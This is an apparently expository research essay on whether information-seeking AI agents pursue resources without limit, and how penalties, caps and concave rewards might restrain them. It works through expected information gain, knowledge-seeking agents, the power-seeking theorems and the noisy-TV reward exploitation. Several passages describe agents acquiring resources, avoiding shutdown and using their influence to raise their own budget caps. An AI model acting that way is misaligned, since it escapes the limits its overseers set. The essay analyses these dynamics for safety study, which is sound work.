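# Limiting the Resources an Information-Seeking Agent Will Use

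## Why an agent that wants knowledge may want resources

An information-seeking agent chooses its actions for what it will learn from them. Several fields study such agents. In Bayesian experimental design, statisticians choose experiments by how useful they expect the results to be, given their current beliefs. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses which data to have labelled or measured. Theorists of artificial intelligence study knowledge-seeking agents, which are idealised agents whose only goal is to gain information about their environment. These fields all give the agent an epistemic objective, a goal defined by what the agent comes to know rather than by a state of the outside world.

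An agent that only wants to find things out may still want money or territory, because finding things out takes samples, instruments, computing time and sometimes the freedom to interfere with its surroundings. If its goal is to learn as much as possible, the goal sets no limit on how much of these it should use. Researchers have proposed penalties for experiments, fixed budgets, reachable targets, and restrictions on tampering with the surroundings. The agent may also show some restraint without them, because there is only so much to learn. To judge any of these measures, we need a precise account of what the agent maximises.

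### Measuring what an experiment teaches

Suppose a pipe in an old house is either copper or lead, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. A test identifies the metal correctly nine times in ten, whichever metal it is, and errors in repeated tests are independent.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, which here means how uncertain the agent still is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. Even odds on two hypotheses give an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits), while certainty gives zero. If the first test points to copper, the agent's probability for copper rises to 0.9 and the entropy drops to 0.325 nats.

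Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. It is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones, which is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the new probability times the logarithm of new over old. For the first test, that is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, which exactly equals the fall in entropy because the starting odds were even. If a second test points to lead, the agent is back at one half and its entropy rises by 0.368 nats, but the KL divergence is 0.511 nats, so the agent has learned something even though it is less sure than before.

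Averaged over all the results that might come, the two ways of counting agree. That average is the expected information gain, or EIG, of an experiment:

EIG = entropy of the prior − expected entropy of the posterior

The prior is the set of beliefs before the result, and the posterior is the set after it. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) equivalently describes EIG as the mutual information between the result and the unknown quantity, which is how much the agent would learn about either one from knowing the other. For the second pipe test, the agent expects agreement with probability 0.82, which would leave 0.066 nats of entropy, and disagreement with probability 0.18, which would leave 0.693. The average remaining entropy is 0.179 nats, so the second test has an EIG of 0.146 nats.

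| Tests planned | Expected entropy left (nats) | Added by the last test (nats) | Chance of naming the metal correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.083 | 97.2% |

The proposal to choose experiments this way goes back to 1956, when the statistician Lindley applied Claude Shannon's measure of information to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The astronomer Loredo, in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, explains that the idea suits the physical sciences because a study there usually ends in a report of what the data imply, not a formal decision. Econometrics and biometrics, by contrast, have obvious costs and benefits to work with. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, says that experiments are usually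 chosen to maximise an information measure, "setting aside experimental costs".

### Two reasons to be curious

One reason to run a test is that a decision depends on the answer. Suppose the owner of the house must buy a fitting, and the right one is worth 100 while the wrong one is worth nothing. The owner expects a value of 50 without a test and 90 with one test. The test's value of information is therefore 40, the amount by which the decision should turn out better if the owner observes first.

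A second test is worth nothing if it is the last. If it agrees with the first, the owner buys the same fitting as before, and if it disagrees, the two fittings are equally likely to be right. Two further tests together are worth 7.2, and perfect knowledge would add only 10, so an owner who pays 10 or more per test will stop after one.

The other reason is curiosity for its own sake, which makes the second test worth 0.146 nats whether or not anybody ever touches the pipe. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observes that in formal models the value of information is never negative, and that information which will never affect a decision has zero value. Those models assume that knowledge has no final value, meaning that nobody values it for itself. An epistemic objective drops that assumption. It also removes the owner's reason for stopping, since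 the calculation doesn't include how much money a nat is worth.

Lindley's rationale for EIG did not come from decision theory, as the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes, but José Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. It treats announcing a probability forecast as the decision, an approach that *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) states in terms of scoring rules. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability its forecast gave to the truth. Its expected score on the pipe is −0.693 before any test and −0.325 after one, and the improvement is the EIG. EIG is therefore a value of information for an agent whose only aim is to state accurate beliefs. Such an agent still has no fitting to buy, so it has no outside stake to weigh against the cost of another test.

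### From learning to resources

The pipe example shows most of the ways resources turn into knowledge. More tests leave less entropy, and so does a better instrument. A single run of a test that is right 99 times in 100 has an EIG of 0.637 nats, more than three runs of the less accurate test. Both facts rest on the agent's ability to ignore an extra reading, which means that an extra reading never lowers how much it expects to know.

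An agent with more computing power can compare more designs, use more realistic models, and get more out of data it already has. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing by thinking longer about the same data, because the data determine its posterior, but real agents are not perfect reasoners. To choose an experiment by EIG, an agent must average over the hypotheses and the possible results, and evaluate the posterior that each result would produce. Loredo names this computational burden as the main reason the theory was not put into practice for decades.

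An agent that wants knowledge may want control over its environment because observation alone sometimes can't show which of two causal hypotheses is true. For example, the hypothesis that A causes B and the hypothesis that B causes A might predict exactly the same observations. Passive observation then has an expected information gain (EIG) of zero, however long it continues. An intervention, which is an action that changes the environment in order to learn from its response, may distinguish the two hypotheses in one step. Control also lets the agent keep its instruments running and avoid being switched off, which would stop it from learning.

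This is a special case of a broader argument about artificial agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because certain "drives" will appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals because those goals would help with almost any final goal. Candidates include self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Bostrom allows that an agent may not seek knowledge it cannot use, or may rely on good expert advice instead. The first exception does not apply to an agent that values knowledge for its own sake, and the second applies only if the agent counts being told something as learning it.

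In the usual argument, curiosity and power both serve some other goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim a more direct link between them. They start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward in any computable environment, which no computer could run. They then consider a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. One term in Self-AIXI's objective penalises the distance between its current policy and the best policy. They reinterpret this term as part of "empowerment", the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Empowerment is high where different choices lead to many distinguishable futures. They conclude that an agent may gather power simply by reducing uncertainty and keeping its options open, even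 when it expects no immediate reward.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its central step seems too weak to support its conclusion. As the agent learns, the penalty shrinks to zero and the approximate measure of empowerment comes to match the exact one, but this doesn't imply that the agent moves to places where the exact measure is high. Empowerment also differs from EIG, because it links actions to outcomes, while EIG links results to unknown facts. An agent in a workshop it understands completely has plenty of empowerment but nothing left to find out. The two overlap mainly while the agent still knows little and has to act to learn.

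### How much the argument proves

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed objection to the general thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which distinguishes three claims that Bostrom's wording combines. Goal Realization holds that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other things. Evidence for Goal Realization is therefore not by itself evidence for the stronger claims.

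Thorstad's main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. If any given set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, roughly speaking, at least as many shuffles favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. Shutdown is a state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, and that training does not assign goals at random. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would go there and stay, so either the danger has an easy fix or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

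*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The agent in the model cares about some regions of the universe and is indifferent to others. It strips resources from the regions it is indifferent to whenever it can use those resources to do better elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible and unsurprising, since people who care little for the welfare of coffee beans grind them up every morning. The interesting claim would be about agents that do care about the regions they might strip.

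That reply does little to reduce the concern for an epistemic objective. An agent that values only knowledge cares about the state of any region only as a source of things to know, so it is the unsurprising case. The complaint about shuffled rewards doesn't apply either, because the designers specified the agent's goal and nobody has to treat it as randomly drawn. Larger samples and better instruments can be shown to raise EIG, so Goal Realization holds. If the agent has no other goal, Goal Pursuit follows whenever getting a resource yields more learning than using the same effort in another way. An agent that also cares about other things may stop acquiring resources much sooner, as people do.

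Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible result with a different argument. Tarsney represents a situation by the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent in it could bring about. Free information never shrinks this set, because the agent can still act as though it had not learned it. (I. J. Good proved the related theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.) If money, energy or computing power enlarges the set in every direction, an agent with randomly drawn preferences will almost surely choose to have more of that resource, and will accept some risk to get it.

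Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and proves that no convergent ranking by power can cover every pair of situations. The results predict most about agents within reach of near-absolute power, and rather little about agents among many rivals of similar strength. We can therefore be fairly confident that agents are pulled towards resources, but not about how strongly. Thorstad remarks that designers might simply bound an agent's utility function or add side-constraints, which raises the practical question of which restraints would hold.

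### What a limit has to limit

An information-seeking agent can run more and larger experiments, use more computation to plan and interpret them, and make more extensive interventions, which are changes to its surroundings made in order to learn. These partly substitute for one another. For example, an agent limited to three tests has reason to look for an instrument that is 99% accurate, and an agent that can't get new data can still spend more computing time on the data it has.

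Arguments about restraint also tend to confuse four different properties.

**Falling marginal returns** mean that the agent learns less from each further unit of a resource than from the one before, as in the table. They don't by themselves stop it from using more. Bostrom imagines an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent keeps checking as long as it expects no more from any other action. Further resources may also become easier to acquire, and Bostrom argues that expansion into space could continue for that reason despite steeply declining benefits. The total gain can also grow without limit even as each gain shrinks, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does.

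**A finite total** means that there is only so much to know. About the pipe, there are 0.693 nats to learn. The information gained from each observation need not shrink before the total is reached. If ten closed boxes each hide a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails, opening the tenth yields 0.693 nats, as much as opening the first, and then there is nothing left to learn. A finite total limits how much the agent can learn but not the resources it may use, because repeating a fallible test never makes it quite certain, and even the hundredth run is expected to add a little information.

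A **resource penalty** is an amount that designers subtract from the objective for each unit of resources the agent uses. Loredo briefly mentions subtracting the costs of experiments from the utility where those costs are definite. With a penalty of 0.1 nats per test, the agent with the pipe stops as soon as one metal leads by two results, because it then has only 0.066 nats left to gain. But someone has to decide how many nats to subtract per unit, and even at 0.1 nats per test there is no maximum number of tests, because the agent keeps testing as long as its results contradict each other.

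**A cap on resources** is a fixed budget that holds regardless of what the agent would learn from the next experiment. It limits only what it counts. If the designers count tests and ignore their size, the agent gains by making each test bigger. A cap also leaves the agent's objective unchanged. An agent limited to two tests on the pipe would expect to gain another 0.083 nats from a limit of three, so it has that much reason to use any influence it has over the limit to raise it.

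## How much there is to learn, and how fast the returns fall

Theorists have proved versions of two claims about idealised information-seeking agents, that they soon run out of things to learn and that each new experiment eventually teaches them so little that they lose interest. Neither result makes an agent stop using resources if learning is all it wants, so such an agent may still need outside restraint.

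### Agents that want only to learn

Laurent Orseau's 2011 paper *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Unlike AIXI, the agent doesn't need anyone to supply rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world completely.

The agent starts with a model class, the set of hypotheses to which it gives some prior probability. Each hypothesis describes how the environment would respond to any sequence of actions. The agent predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains that the 2011 agent earns utility from observations to which this average gave a low probability. In a deterministic environment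 this amounts to seeking knowledge, because an observation can only be improbable if some hypothesis with substantial weight predicted something else. In a noisy environment the agent also earns utility from noise, which teaches it nothing.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, removed that flaw. Their agent, KL-KSA, earns utility when the entropy of its beliefs about which hypothesis is true goes down. On average this is the EIG, which for any action equals

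EIG = sum over hypotheses of (probability of the hypothesis) × KL(its prediction, the average prediction)

An action provides no information if all the hypotheses make the same prediction about its result. In the first test of the copper-or-lead pipe, each hypothesis gives a different reading a probability of 0.9, so the average prediction is even odds. Each hypothesis's prediction diverges from that average by 0.368 nats, which matches the test's EIG.

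KL-KSA also plans ahead. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a version with a finite lifetime, which chooses the plan with the highest EIG over its remaining steps. It will therefore take an action that teaches it nothing if that action leads to a better experiment later. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes, and that it avoids traps it could not escape. Most learning agents have to balance exploring against exploiting, which means using what they already know to earn reward. Aslanides and colleagues point out that a knowledge seeker only has to explore.

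### Why the agent Inq explores less and less

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove that their agent's tendency to explore fades by itself. The agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), mostly tries to earn reward. Sometimes it explores instead, and it is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more.

The argument is simplest for exploration that lasts a single step. Let G be the EIG of the most informative action available. Inq takes that action with probability p, the smaller of η × G and one half. The constant η sets how easily Inq gets distracted.

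1. EIG is the expected fall in entropy. The falls add up over the agent's life, and the entropy of a list of hypotheses cannot go below zero. The agent therefore cannot expect to gain more than H, the entropy of its prior.
2. At each step Inq takes the most informative action with probability p, so it expects to gain at least p × G. Since p is at most η × G, this gain is at least p²/η.
3. Over all steps together, the expected sum of p² is therefore at most η × H.
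4. So far the expectations use the agent's own beliefs, which are an average over hypotheses. The true hypothesis makes up a share w of that average, where w is its prior probability, and p² is never negative. In the true environment, then, the expected sum of p² is at most η × H / w.
5. If a sum of infinitely many non-negative terms is finite, the terms must tend to zero. So p tends to zero, with probability 1.

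Inq also goes on longer expeditions. To complete an expedition of m steps, it has to decide to explore m times in a row, and the same reasoning gives a limit of m × η × H / w on the expected sum of p to the power m + 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the total probability of exploring, over expeditions of every length, also tends to zero. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) use the same argument for agents that explore by handing control to a human mentor.

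Suppose Inq starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Its prior then has an entropy of ln 1,024, which is 6.93 nats or exactly 10 bits, and w is 1/1,024. With η = 1, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, the expected sum of p² is at most about 7,100. The expected number of steps on which Inq explores with a probability of 10% or more is therefore at most 710,000, which is a high limit for learning 10 bits. If the hypotheses are interchangeable, so that Inq explores equally whichever one is true, the factor of 1,024 drops out and the limit falls to 693 steps.

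The proof needs the prior to have finite entropy. This holds for any finite list of hypotheses but can fail for an infinite one. For example, if the nth hypothesis has probability proportional to 1/(n ln² n), starting from n = 2, the probabilities add up to one but the entropy is infinite. Inq's prior covers every computable environment, so Cohen and colleagues make it fall off slightly faster with complexity than the usual prior does, to keep the entropy finite.

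The true environment must also be among the hypotheses, because otherwise w is zero and the limit in step 4 is infinite. Suppose the pipe is really plastic, which the agent never considered, and the test gives each reading half the time. The agent's belief then wanders between copper and lead and keeps returning to even odds forever. Each time, another test appears to be worth 0.368 nats, just as the first one did. An agent whose hypotheses leave out the true environment can therefore keep expecting forever to learn from the next test, even though it learns nothing true.

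Even when both conditions hold, exploration may never end, because the proof limits only the sum of p². If p is 1/t at step t, the squares add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities add up to infinity, and the agent keeps exploring occasionally for as long as it runs. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage of choosing at random, since Inq must never stop checking entirely if it is to find the best way to earn reward.

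### Why a pure knowledge seeker does not become idle

Inq explores less because it also seeks reward. When it has little to learn, it takes the action that it expects to earn the most reward. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp uses an explicit threshold to switch between the two. As Leike and Hutter describe it, BayesExp explores only while the best available EIG is above the threshold, and otherwise pursues reward. The threshold shrinks over time, but the share of steps the agent spends exploring still falls toward zero.

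KL-KSA has no reward to return to. It ranks plans only by EIG, so a plan with an EIG of a billionth of a nat ranks above doing nothing, just as a plan with an EIG of ten nats does. Suppose the tests of the pipe favour copper by ten readings. The odds of copper are then about 3.5 billion to 1, and another test has an EIG of half a billionth of a nat. If the agent has no better experiment to run, it will run this test even if that uses up its last instrument, because it has no other use for the instrument.

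A prior with finite entropy still limits what KL-KSA can expect to learn, though not the resources it may use. The remaining gain can reach exactly zero if the hypotheses are few and the observations have no noise, as when the only unknowns are the contents of ten boxes and the agent has opened them all. The agent is then indifferent between all plans, so its goal gives it no reason to choose a harmless one. If the model class contains every computable environment, the gain never reaches zero, because however long the agent has watched, some hypotheses agree with everything it has seen but predict a change at the next step.

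An information-seeking agent is easier to restrain when the total amount it can learn is finite, because it can never gain more from extra resources than the entropy it has left. As it learns, a smaller and smaller opposing incentive would be enough to keep it from acting, although someone still has to supply that incentive.

### Measuring a continuous quantity

Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of 1,024 hypotheses if every answer is reliable and rules out half of those that remain. But many scientific questions are about a continuous quantity, such as a mass or a temperature, so the agent can always ask for another decimal place.

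Let θ be such a quantity, and let the agent's prior for it be Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 9. Each experiment returns 3θ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the signal strength is 3. The precision of a Gaussian belief is one divided by its variance, and precisions add. The prior contributes 1/9. Each experiment contributes the square of the signal strength divided by the noise variance, which is 9. After N experiments,

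posterior variance = 1 / (1/9 + 9N) = 9 / (1 + 81N)

The entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ ln(2πe v). The constants cancel when we subtract the entropy after the experiments from the entropy before:

EIG(N) = ½ ln(9) − ½ ln(9 / (1 + 81N)) = ½ ln(1 + 81N)

If N is large, one more experiment adds about 1/(2N) nats.

| Experiments | Total EIG (nats) | Added by the last one (nats) | Standard deviation left |
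|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.35 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 0.0050 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 5.65 | 0.00050 | 0.011 |
| 5,989,695 | 10.00 | 0.00000008 | 0.00014 |

The returns fall quickly, but the total information gained has no ceiling, because the logarithm grows without limit. Ten nats take about 6 million experiments. Each further nat multiplies the number of experiments by e², or about 7.4, so the eleventh nat takes another 38 million.

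The proof for Inq fails here at its first step. A finite starting entropy no longer limits the gain, because the entropy of a continuous distribution can fall below zero and keeps falling as the bell curve narrows. Cohen and colleagues prove their result only for countable model classes, whose hypotheses can be listed, and leave continuous ones to future work.

The EIG might have a ceiling under a different prior, but for any prior with variance 9 it cannot exceed ½ ln(1 + 81N) if the experiments are the same. This is because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, a textbook theorem that *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) also relies on.

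Designers can cap the total by asking a coarser question. If they only want θ to the nearest thousandth, there are about 9.4 nats to learn. A flawed instrument can also cap it. If every reading includes the same unknown offset, with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging removes the independent noise but not the offset. The total then levels off at 4.50 nats, as much as 100 experiments would yield with an instrument that had no offset. At that point the agent has a strong reason to get another instrument, since repeating the experiment would teach it little.

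An agent that learns less from each successive experiment may not learn less each year, or from each unit of money it spends. If it puts its resources into growth, for example, it might double its total number of experiments, N, every year. Once N is large, each doubling adds ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, so the agent learns as much in its fiftieth year as in its twentieth. Doubling the signal strength has the same effect as running four times as many experiments, so better technology is attractive for the same reason.

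The agent may also switch to measuring a different quantity. A second measurement of θ adds only 0.34 nats, while a first measurement of another quantity with the same prior adds 2.20. Measuring ten independent quantities once each yields 22.0 nats, compared with 3.35 from measuring one quantity ten times. Falling returns on any single question therefore push a knowledge seeker towards things it has not yet examined, and its returns stay level for as long as it can reach new ones.

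### When returns fall, and when they rise

Submodularity is the formal name for diminishing returns from adding items to a set. An information measure is submodular if adding an observation to a collection always gains at least as much as adding it to a larger collection that contains the first. Many guarantees for choosing experiments one at a time depend on this property.

EIG is submodular if the observations are independent once the truth is known, as the tests of the pipe are. The EIG of a new observation is its entropy given the observations the agent already has, minus its entropy given those observations and the truth. Under independence, earlier observations don't change the second entropy. The first can only shrink, on average, as observations accumulate, so the EIG shrinks with it. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* has a related result for an agent that explores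 an unknown physical system in rounds. The agent gains less information in the latest round than its average over the rounds so far.

These results concern plans, and a particular run can go differently. For example, if the first two tests of the pipe disagree, a third test has as high an EIG as the first. An agent confused by surprising results has more reason to experiment than it had before.

Without independence, returns can rise even on average. Let A and B be two fair coin flips, and suppose the agent wants to know whether they differ (the function called XOR, for "exclusive or"). Seeing either flip alone leaves the answer at even odds, so each has an EIG of zero by itself. Seeing both settles the question and yields 0.693 nats. Once the agent knows the answer, A determines B, so the independence condition fails. A one-time pad, the classic unbreakable cipher, works the same way. Neither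 the ciphertext nor the key alone reveals anything about the message, but anyone with both can read it.

The example extends to any number of coins. If the question is whether the number of heads among twenty coins is odd, an agent learns nothing about the answer until it sees the twentieth coin. An agent that looks only one observation ahead would never start, while one that plans ahead, like KL-KSA, would collect all twenty observations and, after the nineteenth, would give up a great deal to get the last. Its interest would increase as it observed more coins, so designers could not rely on diminishing returns to weaken it.

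### The first small piece of information

Returns can also rise at the beginning. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. When that happens and a larger amount is worth something, the marginal value must rise at some point.

Suppose the homeowner is already 70% sure that the pipe is copper, and the right fitting is again worth 100. A test that is right six times in ten has no value, because even if it points to lead, copper is still 61% likely and the owner still buys the copper fitting. Only a test that is right more than 70% of the time has any value.

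| Accuracy of the test | Value to the owner | EIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.017 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.069 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.164 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.316 |
| 100% | 30 | 0.611 |

An agent that values knowledge for its own sake does learn something from the weaker tests, but its returns also keep rising, all the way to 100% accuracy. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy adds 0.017 nats, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.295. If each improvement takes the same resources, the agent has more reason to improve a good instrument than a bad one.

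Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain which assumptions make the marginal value of information zero when the agent has none. Without information, the readings are meaningless, so the best action is the same whatever the reading. A little information could raise the value in two ways. It could change the action, but the old action was already the best one, so a slight adjustment has no first-order effect. It could also change the probabilities of the readings, but those changes add up to zero because probabilities sum to one. Since every reading leads to the same action and payoff when there is no information, these changes have no first-order effect on the value either.

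This argument requires the probabilities of the readings to change smoothly as information increases from zero. The best action must also change continuously, starting from a single action that the agent would take after any reading. An owner at even odds violates the condition on actions, because both fittings are equally good before the test and even slight evidence can decide between them. A test with accuracy q is then worth 100q − 50, which rises as soon as q exceeds one half. The result can also fail for a test that nearly always shows nothing but has a small chance of proving that the pipe is lead, because a positive result makes the agent certain however small that chance is.

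It is less clear how often the conditions hold. Chade and Schlee called them "fairly strong" in the abstract of an earlier version, *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000). A year later they still thought so, but added that rising returns are difficult to rule out in a very general model. Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition that depends only on the experiment, not on the preferences of the person using it.

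Chade and Schlee cite a result by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that, when information is measured in independent observations, the marginal value of another observation eventually falls. But they also construct a simple decision problem in which the value of information rises ever faster as the sample grows. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, give conditions under which information has increasing marginal utility over its whole range.

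Radner and Stiglitz noted that as the price of information falls, an agent in this position goes straight from buying none to buying a lot. A price on information might therefore stop some agents from starting an investigation, but it wouldn't necessarily turn a large investigation into a small one.

In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) replies that the result depends on how economists measure the quantity of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far beliefs move on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy, and lets the decision maker choose the most useful experiment of each size. The value of information is then concave, so marginal returns never rise, and the first small amount has a positive value.

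The proof works by mixing experiments. An agent can toss a coin to decide which of two experiments to run. On average, it gets the midpoint of their amounts of information and the midpoint of their values, so the best experiment that provides that much information must be at least as good. For the owner who is 70% sure, a perfect test provides 0.611 nats and is worth 30, while the 60% test provides 0.017 nats and is worth nothing. The owner could get the same 0.017 nats on average by running the perfect test with a probability of 2.8%, which is worth 0.83. Small amounts of information were worthless only because the owner had to get them from a bad test. Whitmeyer shows that if an adversary instead chooses the least useful experiment for each amount of information, small amounts are worthless for almost any prior.

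This answers the economists' puzzle, but it does little to restrain a knowledge seeker. If information is measured by its EIG, such an agent values every nat equally, so its returns stay constant. Restraint depends on how many resources each nat takes, which a measure based on beliefs doesn't include.

### Rewarding knowledge at a falling rate

Designers could try to build diminishing returns into the objective by rewarding the agent with an increasing, concave function g(I) of its total information I, so that each further nat adds less reward than the one before. One candidate is the square root of I. Another is 1 − e^(−I), which never exceeds 1 however much the agent learns.

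If the agent knows how much it will learn from each plan, and using resources carries no penalty, applying g doesn't change which plan is best. Let A be the plan that yields the most information, so that I(A) ≥ I(B) for every other plan B. Since g is increasing, g(I(A)) ≥ g(I(B)), so A is still the best, whether or not g is concave.

The Gaussian quantity is such a case, because the fall in entropy does not depend on the readings and the agent can calculate it in advance. With a reward of 1 − e^(−I), 100 experiments yield 0.989 and 6 million yield 0.99995. The extra reward is tiny, but no penalty offsets it, so the agent runs the 6 million. Concavity could make a difference only if experiments carried a penalty or if g stopped rising at some level.

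Applying g to each experiment separately would make matters worse. The Nth measurement of the Gaussian quantity adds about 1/(2N) nats, and the square root of a small number is much larger than the number. The rewards for N measurements add up to roughly the square root of 2N. With a hundred times as many experiments, the agent would receive about ten times the reward but gain only 2.3 nats more information. More generally, a concave reward for each step gives the agent an incentive to spread its learning over more steps.

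The proof no longer applies if the agent is unsure how much it will learn from a plan and the designers reward the information it actually gains. The agent then maximises the expected value of g(I), and a concave g makes it averse to risk. Suppose one plan yields 4 nats for certain, while another yields 10 nats or nothing with equal probability, an average of 5. With a square-root reward, the expected reward is 2 for the certain plan and 1.58 for the gamble, so the agent prefers the certain plan. That plan may well use more resources, if its certainty comes from spare instruments and repeated runs.

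With a sufficiently concave reward, an agent may refuse a test that uses no resources. Suppose the agent starts with even odds about the pipe, and its reward is 1 − e^(−5I), where I is the KL divergence from those even odds to its final beliefs. One test yields 0.368 nats whatever the reading, for a reward of 0.841. Two tests yield 0.627 nats if they agree, which has a probability of 0.82, and nothing if they disagree. The expected reward from two tests is 0.784, so an agent choosing between exactly one test and exactly two will choose one.

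This restraint disappears if the agent may run as many tests as it likes. It can then keep testing until one metal leads by two readings, which takes 2.4 tests on average and is practically certain to yield 0.627 nats and a reward of 0.957. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the reward slightly. The same risk aversion that made the agent refuse a second test now gives it a reason to keep testing until it is sure.

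## When the measure of information can be inflated

A limit on how much an agent can learn restrains it only if its reward depends on what it actually learns. Designers can rarely compute information gain exactly, so they reward something easier to measure, such as surprise, prediction error or an estimate of expected information gain. An agent can often keep increasing these measures long after it has stopped learning.

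### Noise that counts as information

Suppose the agent testing the copper-or-lead pipe also has a coin that it knows to be fair. A flip has an EIG of zero, so KL-KSA has no interest in the coin. Orseau's 2011 agent does, because it also earns utility from noise. In the version that Aslanides and colleagues call the Shannon agent, the utility is minus the logarithm of the observation's probability. The agent therefore expects to earn the entropy of its own prediction, which has two parts:

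entropy of the prediction = EIG + average noise

Here the noise is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true.

| Action | Entropy of the prediction (nats) | EIG (nats) | Noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pipe test | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Second pipe test | 0.471 | 0.146 | 0.325 |
| Any flip of the coin | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A look at a screen that shows one of a million equally likely pictures | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |

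After one pipe test, the Shannon agent would rather flip the coin than test the pipe again. It would much rather watch the screen, and it would gain from a larger one. Its returns from watching never fall, because the thousandth picture is as unpredictable as the first.

Aslanides and colleagues ran such agents in a small simulated maze containing a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. When the dispenser's location was the only unknown, an agent that found it had nothing left to learn. Only the random rewards were still unpredictable, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed beside the dispenser, while KL-KSA wandered at random. When the maze's layout was also unknown, KL-KSA explored considerably more than the others. In one run it ignored the dispenser and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440.

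Most curious programs in machine learning train a neural network to predict the next observation and reward the agent for the network's errors, rather than keeping a probability for every hypothesis. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in many video games. In a brick-breaking game, the agent tried to stay alive because losing its last life would bring back an unbroken wall of bricks, which it could already predict.

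The researchers also built a version of a thought experiment called the noisy TV problem. They put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent earned a reward for reaching the last room and a bonus for prediction error. Without the television, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently. Even a perfect model can't predict a random channel, so its average bonus would equal the channel's entropy, as it does for the Shannon agent.

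Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model class that is too simple, or a partial view of the surroundings can cause the same problem even when the environment isn't truly random. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is deterministic, but an agent that can't work out its formula could collect prediction errors from it forever.

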